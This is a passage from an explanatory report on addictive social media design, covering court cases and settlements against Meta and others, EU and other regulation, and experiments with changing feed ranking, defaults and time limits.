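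Comparisons with tobacco usually concern what companies knew and kept quiet about, as in the Meta employee's remark about Project Mercury. They fail on the scale and certainty of the harm, because smoking kills up to half of the people who don't give it up, whereas the average effects of social media are small and disputed. But platforms have the worse incentive in one respect. Bhargava and Velasquez note that a tobacco company earns the same from a packet whether the customer smokes it or throws it away, while a platform funded by advertising needs people to keep watching.

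Cars may be the most useful comparison, because they do a great deal of good and their users also have duties. American carmakers long blamed crashes on bad driving. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader argued that design made crashes more likely and injuries worse, and Congress provided for national safety standards the following year. Drivers still have to stay sober. The comparison is imperfect because investigators can usually establish what happened in a crash, which is much harder with a teenager's depression, and because carmakers don't earn more when their customers crash.

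The law has never limited unsafe design to products that malfunction. Some people still doubt comparisons between social media and unsafe products, including Pearce, who writes in *You need to pay better attention* that he struggles to think of social media addiction as a product-liability problem. One reason for doubt is that a dangerous product often has a defect, such as a faulty brake, whereas a feed that keeps someone watching is doing what its designers intended. But a car with a rigid steering column that crushes drivers' chests may also have been built exactly as planned.

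### Shared responsibility, blame and repair

Holding one person responsible doesn't necessarily make another less responsible. If a child drowns while a lifeguard is asleep and the father is looking at his phone, both have failed the child, and neither can use the other's failure as an excuse. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court reasoned similarly about companies. It found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and others shared responsibility for the harm, but that this did not excuse Meta from its own part. The court did take their contribution into account when deciding how much Meta should pay.

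Blame can also require more than a duty to repair harm does. To blame a company, we need to show that it knew or should have known about a risk and had a reasonable alternative. But a demolition firm that uses explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution, because it chose the activity and profits from it.

A small company that copied infinite scroll in 2010, before much was known about its effects, might deserve little blame. It could still have a duty to change the feature now if evidence shows that infinite scroll keeps children awake. A company whose own staff had warned it about this would deserve blame as well.

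A user's choices can affect how much responsibility the designer bears. If a healthy adult ignores a working time limit, watches videos until 3 a.m. and misses his shift, he can't reasonably expect the app's maker to pay his lost wages. He would have a much better claim if the app had repeatedly switched the limit off without telling him.

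## How courts and regulators assign responsibility

The man whose app kept switching off his time limit could recover his lost wages only if he persuaded a court that the app had helped to make him miss his shift. A state suing over a public nuisance must instead show harm to a whole community. The European Commission can act against a large platform for failing to study and reduce a risk, without identifying a victim. By December 2026, courts and regulators had used all three approaches against social media companies, most often Meta.

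### Negligent design and failure to warn

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. It might design a product carelessly or fail to warn people about a danger. A 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, made both claims against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. She told a Los Angeles jury that she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had.

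On 25 March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta has to pay 70% of this, or $4.2 million, and Google the other $1.8 million. TikTok and Snapchat had settled with her before the trial.

The companies' main defence was that her troubles had other causes. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury had to decide whether the design of Instagram and YouTube had caused her distress, and whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems. It did not have to decide whether the apps had created those problems. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider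 to have contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way. Jurors could therefore believe everything in the records about her home and still find for her. For the same reason, Meta's reply that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" does not address whether her use was a substantial factor.

The 70% is Meta's share of the damages, and does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of Kaley's depression. Juries don't publish reasons, so the verdict also gives little indication of how strong the jurors found the evidence of causation. Much of the evidence concerned the companies' conduct. In one internal document, for example, Meta staff wrote that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". This is good evidence that the company wanted users below its own minimum age of 13, but it doesn't show how Instagram affected Kaley.

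In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube did so within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Appeal judges rarely reweigh evidence, such as evidence about a plaintiff's home life, and are more likely to consider whether the law allowed such a claim at all. Their decision will matter to about 2,000 similar lawsuits, for which Kaley's was a test case, although her verdict does not bind other juries.

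### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has long protected American technology companies from liability for what people post. It prevents courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provided. The victim of a libellous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if the same letter appears on Facebook, the victim can sue only the person who wrote it.

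Kaley's lawyers avoided this obstacle by suing over features the companies had built, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Other courts had already accepted similar arguments. After a fatal crash, parents sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the case proceed because the complaint concerned Snap's own design.

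Recommendations are harder to classify because the company chooses the item but someone else made it. In 2019, a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations. In 2024, another in Philadelphia held that the law did not protect TikTok from certain claims over the death of a ten-year-old girl. She had accidentally hanged herself after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge". The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression.

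| Complaint | What the company would have to change | Does Section 230 block the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The app failed to delete a harmful video | The posts it carries | Yes |
| The app sent alerts at 2 a.m. | A feature it built | Usually not |
| The app recommended the harmful video | Which posts it shows to whom | Courts disagree |

A company can turn off autoplay without removing or demoting any post. This is a response to companies, which can argue that any complaint about a feature such as infinite scroll is really about the posts, because nobody would stay up scrolling through an empty feed. The response doesn't work for ranking, because any change to the ranking changes which posts people see.

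The First Amendment to the US Constitution is a separate obstacle because it limits the power of legislatures and courts to restrict speech, including editorial choices such as which articles a newspaper prints. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform also makes such choices when it builds a feed using its own standards for what is acceptable. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Most large feeds do both, removing or demoting some posts under the company's rules and ranking the rest largely by predicted engagement.

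A company that argues its ranked feed is its own speech strengthens its First Amendment defence but weakens its defence under Section 230, which protects it only from liability for other people's material.

### Public nuisance in New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, and the case went to trial in two stages. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, a total of $375 million.

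Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court then heard the state's other claim, public nuisance, without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public, and the usual examples are smoke and polluted water. In his judgment of 6 August 2026, he found that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance.

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what Judge Biedscheid could order. They argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions and repair the damage, but can't close it, obstruct production or make its owner treat illnesses the factory did not cause. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. In his version, the platforms are the factory, posts and advertisements are its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation are the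 pollution. The pollution spreads because schools, hospitals and the police have to deal with the consequences. He was answering Meta's argument that its services are private and that the state was describing many separate injuries.

The comparison is imperfect, because smoke reaches neighbours who never bought anything from the factory. If a product is a nuisance whenever its injuries burden hospitals, alcohol and fast food could be nuisances too. Oklahoma's Supreme Court raised a similar concern in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson. Biedscheid relied instead on decisions from other states and on a 1940 New Mexico case about an unqualified man practising medicine, which involved no shared land or water.

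Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. He cut it to five years, because a longer one would have covered harms that did not yet exist, and reduced the amount again to allow for other companies' contribution. He also refused to make Meta pay for new clinics.

For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must:

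- stop most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours;
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them;
- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day;
- prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with them.

These duties last for five years, though the clock stops during an appeal if Meta pays a bond.

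### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Biedscheid also found that algorithmic recommendations "can create harmful feedback loops", yet he granted no relief over the design of Meta's algorithms.

One practical reason was that he found the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". A court can check whether Meta sent a notification at 11 p.m., but would struggle to check whether it had optimised a feed for well-being. The state could have avoided this problem by asking for something more specific, such as a date-ordered feed for every user under 18.

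His other objection, which better drafting would not have removed, was that changing the ranking would change how Meta displays posts and would therefore probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment. He applied the same reasoning to autoplay and infinite scroll. He was willing to restrict notifications and like counts because he considered them the features least connected with content.

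This distinction is hard to apply consistently. A teenager who reaches the 90-hour limit can't see any posts on either platform until the next month, but one whose autoplay is off can still see them all. The limit therefore seems to restrict more speech than the change he refused to order. Hiding like counts may also be legally risky. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a California rule hiding them from minors by default probably violated the First Amendment. New Mexico is outside that court's territory, so the decision did not bind Biedscheid.

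He restricted recommendations in only one respect, by barring Meta from recommending a minor's account to an adult with no existing connection to the child. In 2020 a Meta employee had written that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke company rules. The prohibition is specific enough for a court to enforce, and it leaves the order of posts unchanged.

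To address feedback loops, Biedscheid had to rely on informing users, so Meta must show new teenage users a daily screen for their first 30 days about subjects such as rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm. He had found Meta responsible for the loops, but his order leaves teenagers to manage them. Teenagers in the University of Bristol's interviews found such controls ineffective, so the screens may not be enough. Biedscheid thought legislatures should deal with autoplay and infinite scroll because legislation can bind the whole industry.

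### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with most American states and agreed to some of the measures the New Mexico judge had felt unable to order. The states had accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use, of misleading the public, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

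News reports valued the deal at either $17 billion or $18 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* explains that the smaller figure excludes a separate agreement with Texas. Much of the money is conditional. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) puts the guaranteed part at 70%, or about $12.7 billion over ten years.

| Amount | What it covers |
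|---|---|
| Up to $17.1 billion | The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
| More than $1 billion | Texas |
| About $18 billion | Both agreements together |
| About $12.7 billion | The part Meta must pay whatever its rivals do |
| About $5.3 billion | The part that depends on its rivals |

Meta will pay the conditional part of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make comparable payments, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Reuters includes Snap among the companies that must adopt the protections.

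The guaranteed payments average about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. They are also modest compared with the New Mexico judgment, in which the penalty and the fund total $942 million, or about $450 per resident. California will receive at most about $2.1 billion, or $54 per resident. An appeal could reduce New Mexico's award, so other states have good reason to accept less.

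*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes a settlement that limits users under 18 to two hours a day and blocks use from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. If rivals agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also block notifications at night and during school hours, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and pay for an independent auditor. Most of these obligations last for ten years.

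Linking the strictest limits to rivals addresses the competition problem that worried the New Mexico judge. Meta accepts some limits immediately but does not have to accept the strictest ones while teenagers can move to TikTok instead. The states have more than $5 billion to gain from bringing the other companies in.

Within four months of the settlement taking effect, teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that is not personalised. A court might have violated the First Amendment by ordering such a feed, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 1986 that a company can agree to more than a court could have ordered after a trial. However, the feed is optional, so teenagers have to know about it and prefer it to one tailored to hold their attention.

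Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. It had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely if not impossible, but even a small chance of paying a fraction of it would be a reason to settle, so the agreement is weak evidence that Meta was at fault. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims.

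### The European duty to reduce risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to look for "systemic risks" in their services (Article 34) and to reduce them by reasonable, proportionate and effective means (Article 35). A regulator enforcing these duties can fault a company for ignoring a foreseeable danger without having to prove that its feed made a particular child ill.

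On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and said that constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into "autopilot mode". It faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and for failing to consider harm to "vulnerable adults" as well as minors. The Commission in effect rejected the defence that users and families could protect themselves, because it considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents.

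Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025. In July the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta that again named vulnerable adults.

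The legal basis for these cases is open to dispute. Article 34 does not mention addictive design. The closest wording is in Recital 83, part of the law's preamble, which mentions interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". A recital can help judges interpret an article but can't create a duty by itself. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* argues that Article 34 covers such designs anyway, because it refers to people's physical and mental well-being. That reading is reasonable, but the article's wording is "serious negative consequences" for well-being, and TikTok could argue that the small average effects in most trials do not qualify. The Commission's best reply is that a risk can be serious because of its effect on a minority.

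In November the European Commission extended its objections from individual features to the feedback loop. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns what it calls the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the Commission objects to TikTok repeatedly recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. This objection covers feeds that are merely repetitive, so the Commission may not need evidence that the videos became more extreme.

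Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that the Commission's finding closely matches Amnesty International's audits, and calls for binding design rules instead of quick fixes. Her concern is understandable, because a duty to take reasonable measures lets the company propose what is reasonable. The findings are also preliminary, so a company can see the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

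### An off switch for Europeans

The Commission has also proposed two laws that would address addictive design by name, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that these are the first EU texts to use the term in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal.

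Under the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision, just as buying something does. A design that manipulated someone into scrolling for another hour could therefore be unfair even if they spent nothing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say that the change only makes existing interpretations explicit, but they welcome the clarity.

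For features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use, the proposal mainly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the law. She also notes that 58% of those who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation wanted users to opt in. People who answer such consultations are seldom typical, so this is weak evidence of public opinion. Meta's figures on like counts are stronger evidence for her position, since few people hid the counts when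 they had to find the setting themselves.

The proposal also changes the definition of vulnerability. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the new test would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". This could protect a recently widowed accountant, whom a rule based only on age or infirmity might not cover. But ordinary loneliness or exhaustion might not be grave enough to qualify.

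Older people may gain less than children from the rules on advertising. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerability, but the published article covers only minors and the use of sensitive data such as health records. An advertising system that targets an older man because his clicks suggest he falls for investment scams might involve neither.

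### China's rules for the young and the old

China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022, with specific provisions for minors and older people. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and must offer a convenient way to turn off personalised recommendations. They may not use recommendations to draw minors into internet addiction. For older people, they must take account of needs such as travel, medical care and shopping, and must detect and deal with content connected to fraud.

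The duty to look for fraud fits the evidence on older users better than a time limit would, because their best-documented losses are financial. By contrast, the American limits on notifications and hours of use apply only to people under 18. But China's rules have not stopped companies from optimising for engagement. Kuaishou's engineers were still publishing gains in watch time and return visits in 2026. This optimisation does not necessarily break the rules, which prohibit inducing addiction but do not specify how much optimisation is too much.

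### Age limits and feed limits

Australia has instead restricted who may have an account. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The legal duty falls on companies, and children and parents face no penalty, but in practice the law restricts users. It does not require companies to improve the feeds users receive once they turn 16, and younger children can still watch YouTube without logging in.

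The Australian government reported that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. This is a large number, but one child may have had several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones with a false age. The number also doesn't measure effects on health. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has commissioned an evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner.

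The ban will be difficult to evaluate because it began everywhere in the country on the same day. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over it, who are otherwise much alike. But the ban also affects a sixteen-year-old whose younger friends have all lost their accounts, so this comparison might understate its effect. The nationwide start is also the best argument for a national limit, because removing everyone under 16 at once could free teenagers who stay on Instagram only because their classmates use it.

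Reddit challenged the Australian law in the country's High Court within days of it taking effect, arguing that it burdens political communication. Sixteen-year-olds can vote in some countries, and a fifteen-year-old may already want to follow politics or find other gay teenagers. A ban prevents these uses as well as compulsive ones.

Of the measures described here, California's 2024 law comes closest to prohibiting the feedback loop. Children can keep their accounts, but without a parent's consent, a company may not give a minor an "addictive feed", which roughly means one that selects or orders other people's posts using information about the user. A fifteen-year-old could still subscribe to a guitar teacher and see each new lesson, but the app could not offer her more clips because she had paused on one.

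NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to block the whole law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of it stand, but not the rule on like counts. The judges reasoned that personalised feeds may differ in whether they express a company's views, so a court would need to examine each one. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately over their own feeds in November 2025.

Until the end of 2026, California's restrictions apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, companies must treat users as minors unless they have reasonably determined that the users are adults, which means also checking or estimating the age of adults. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on that requirement because it was not yet in force.

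## What designers can change and what it achieves

California's law restricts one kind of feed for children but doesn't specify a replacement. Designers can show posts in date order, or they can keep a personalised feed and change what its ranking score rewards, limit how narrow its range of content becomes, choose different default settings, or give users better controls. Changing the score has a broader effect than adding a button because it affects every item that everyone sees, including people who would never press the button.

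### Changing what the score rewards

A platform can ask a small random sample of users about a video they have just seen, and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It then adds the prediction to the ranking score. In the earlier example, when watching to the end has a weight of 3, the street quarrel outranks the guitar lesson. Suppose the app now adds the predicted chance that the viewer would call a clip worth her time, with a weight of 1.

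| Clip | Score from engagement | Chance she calls it worth her time | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street quarrel | 1.79 | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| Guitar lesson | 1.67 | 0.70 | 2.37 |
| Comedy sketch | 1.50 | 0.65 | 2.15 |

The quarrel drops from first place to last. With a weight below 0.3, the quarrel would have stayed first, so a company could truthfully advertise that it listens to surveys even if its feed hardly changed.

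Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. Facebook asks some users how well a short video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the company's older rules classed a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

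Asking users what they want can therefore be good for business, but whether it benefits them depends on the question. A girl with an eating disorder who is asked how well a diet video matches her interests might truthfully answer "very well".

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, chose a question even closer to the company's own goal. In *Retentive Relevance*, they asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall, and anything in between keeps its score. In a 14-day test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%. These are improvements, but the question doesn't distinguish people who value the app from people who can't keep away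 from it, because both would say they were very likely to return.

Platforms can also rank posts higher for signs of quality or lower for signs of dislike. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook trained a model on people clicking the "X" to dismiss a post. Using the model's predictions in ranking raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. In another test, adding a "worth your time" prediction to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

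Designers can add a second ranking criterion without showing users fewer of the posts they want. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by whether readers wanted to see them, and favoured tweets less hostile to the other political side only to break ties. Readers got just as many of the tweets they wanted, with less anger and hostility than in the other three feeds in the study.

An independent experiment shows that some changes to feeds have little effect on engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. It tested five changes, including moving compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed and adding news from reliable sources. On average, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19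 seconds more on X.

The new feeds slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations, but did not affect well-being. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of two versions that added news or posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, and a change by the platforms themselves might have had larger effects.

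Better feeds may improve well-being too little for most tests to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The platforms at their workshop had more success with specific problems, such as unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

Short tests can also mislead. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiment, time fell by an average of 20% over three months. The two feeds may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is a good reason to use holdout tests, which keep a random group of users on the old version for months or years. Facebook's clickbait filters and YouTube's demotion of "trashy"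 videos, described earlier, both seemed to hurt the platforms at first but benefited them later. Holdouts are expensive because the company has to maintain two versions and leave some users with the one it thinks is worse.

### Limiting the feedback loop

A cap is a simple way to stop a feed from filling up with one subject. In the earlier example, sad videos grew from half of the sixteen-year-old's feed to 88% after 20 rounds. If the app allowed no more than three sad clips in every ten, their share would stay at 30%. But the system would still record that she watches sad clips for longer, so if the company dropped the cap after 20 rounds, the share would jump to 88%. Resetting her history once would only delay the problem, because the share would reach 88% again after another 20 rounds. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly argue that a one-time correction to make recommendations fairer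 may fail because the loop continues and can recreate the problem.

Capping every subject would also interrupt the widower's concerts, but capping only harmful subjects requires software that can recognise them. Meta's existing tools missed nearly all the sensitive posts in its study of teenagers.

Forced variety avoids some of this difficulty because the app doesn't need to identify which subjects are harmful. Kuaishou's random insertions, for example, helped it discover interests that its usual ranking had missed. But some of the inserted videos will bore or upset the user.

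A more targeted method is to make the penalty depend on how vulnerable the user is. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues calculate an adjusted score for each item:

adjusted score = r − α·v·ρ + β·v·τ

Here, r is the predicted chance that the user will engage, v is the user's vulnerability from 0 to 1, ρ is the item's risk, and τ is its therapeutic value. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. Negative scores become zero. For someone in no distress, v is 0 and the ranking stays the same.

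The separate bonus matters because recovery videos often discuss the same subjects as harmful ones. Suppose a platform could show a user in severe crisis (v = 1) either a video of diet tips (ρ = 0.8, τ = 0.1) or someone's account of recovering from anorexia (ρ = 0.5, τ = 0.8). Both constants are 0.2, as in the researchers' main simulation.

| Video | Predicted engagement | With the penalty only | With the penalty and bonus |
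|---|---|---|---|
| Diet tips | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Recovery story | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The penalty alone lowers the scores of both the diet tips and the recovery story, and the diet tips still rank first. Adding the bonus puts the recovery story first. With a much larger penalty and no bonus, the system could hide both posts. Even with two scores, posts are difficult to label because Griffiths and colleagues judged that half of the recovery posts they examined contained elements that encourage eating disorders.

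In the film simulation, the method removed all harmful items from the top ten once vulnerability reached 0.56. At maximum vulnerability, a standard measure of how well the recommendations matched users' tastes fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for someone in crisis, which is reasonable if the system has identified the crisis correctly. But a real platform would have to infer users' mental states from their behaviour, which is intrusive and would sometimes give the wrong result.

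Cunningham and colleagues mention adjusting YouTube's recommender to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users who see the most of it, instead of reducing the average across all users. This method doesn't require a diagnosis.

As mentioned earlier, a penalty can also fail because it treats the user's tastes as fixed. In the model from *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, the platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find them elsewhere. Let c be the chance that she accepts a recommendation, and h the chance that she picks something harmful if she doesn't. With a penalty of strength λ, the platform tries to maximise:

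c − λ(1 − c)h = c(1 + λh) − λh

If h is fixed, a higher c always gives a higher total, whatever the value of λ, so engineers could make the penalty a hundred times larger without changing any recommendations.

Now suppose that gloomy videos gradually make harmful material more appealing. She accepts 80% of gloomy recommendations, but they raise h from 10% to 30%, so her chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. She accepts only 75% of comedy recommendations, but h stays at 10% and her chance of harm is 2.5%. A system that ignores the change in her tastes will choose the gloomy videos no matter how large the penalty is.

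In a simulation based on ratings of science fiction films, a recommendation system that accounted for changing tastes reduced the chance of harm from 5.4% to 3.7% and increased the chance that users accepted a recommendation from 75% to 81%. However, the main complaint about real feeds is that they themselves recommend harmful material, and the simulation leaves this out.

### Removing personalisation

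The best-known test of a date-ordered feed is the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). People given the date-ordered feed spent less time on both platforms but saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Their political attitudes did not change significantly over the three months.

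The experiment is now partly of historical interest because feeds rely much more on posts from strangers than they used to. Social Media Today reports that AI recommendations came to account for about 40% of what people saw on Instagram. Limiting feeds to posts from followed accounts would therefore remove more content now than when recommendations were rarer.

A later experiment on X suggests that turning off an algorithm may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved some political opinions to the right. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no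 comparable effect on opinions, and neither change significantly affected well-being.

One reason for the difference is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Similarly, a girl who had followed several dieting accounts at an app's suggestion would still see their posts if her feed were switched to date order.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a more drastic change on an Indian short-video app. About 2 million users received randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones. They spent 35% less time on the app and saw 27% fewer posts attacking minorities, but the effect depended on what they had watched before.

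| Users | Hateful posts seen in a month, personalised feed | Hateful posts seen in a month, random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest previous exposure | 38 | about 19 |
| Lowest previous exposure | 10 | 13 |

A random feed moves what everyone sees towards the average. If diet videos followed the same pattern, a random feed would help a patient whose feed was full of them but show more of them to people who had seen hardly any. People also compensated for the change. They became 18% more likely to share a hateful post they saw, and those most affected reported spending more time on other apps. If only one company removes personalisation, it may lose the users it most wants to protect to a rival that still personalises its feed.

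These experiments mainly concern politics and hate speech, and none of them tested whether a different feed improves teenagers' health.

### Changing defaults

Turning off autoplay is a small change that can have a large effect. Schaffner and colleagues' Netflix experiment followed 76 moderate or heavy viewers, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*. Half of them turned autoplay off. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports that this group watched 21 minutes less a day and had sessions 17 minutes shorter. The average gap between viewings within a session grew by only 24 seconds, so even a short pause may be enough for people to decide to stop.

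The study was small, and participants knew what had changed. The result may not apply to short-video apps, where people often swipe to the next clip themselves. Those apps would need a different kind of pause. TechSpot reports that Meta's settlement with the states includes compulsory interruptions for teenagers after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of scrolling.

Hiding like counts seems to have less effect. An internal Instagram study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that hiding them reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

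The case for blocking an app overnight is more direct, because a teenager can't stay up scrolling through an app that won't open. But she may use another app instead of sleeping. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in making that argument, because it wants its rivals to accept the same limits, but Kalra's survey found similar behaviour. A fair test would measure sleep and total phone use, not just time on Instagram. It would also need to leave messaging available, as Meta's new daily limit does, so that teenagers could still reach their friends.

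Defaults tend to have larger effects than optional settings because so few people change settings. On most of the platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few percent of people used the ranking controls. Suppose a date-ordered feed reduces a person's use by 20%. Total use falls by 0.6% if 3% of users choose that feed, but by 7% if it is the default and 35% keep it, which is the share of users who left like counts hidden on Instagram.

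Some people leave settings alone because they don't know the settings exist. Young users found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications, according to internal Meta documents. Others would have to make the change when they least want to stop using the platform. A default also reaches a teenager's friends: if she alone hides like counts, her classmates can still compare theirs, but a default can hide them for the whole class.

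### Giving users tools

A default does little if users can dismiss it easily. TikTok gave teenagers a default daily limit of 60 minutes, but they could continue by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024, the limit reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The limits in the Digital Addiction experiment, which most participants could not override immediately, reduced use by 22 minutes a day. The comparison is rough because those participants were adults who set their own limits, but it suggests that a limit has to be hard to ignore in the moment.

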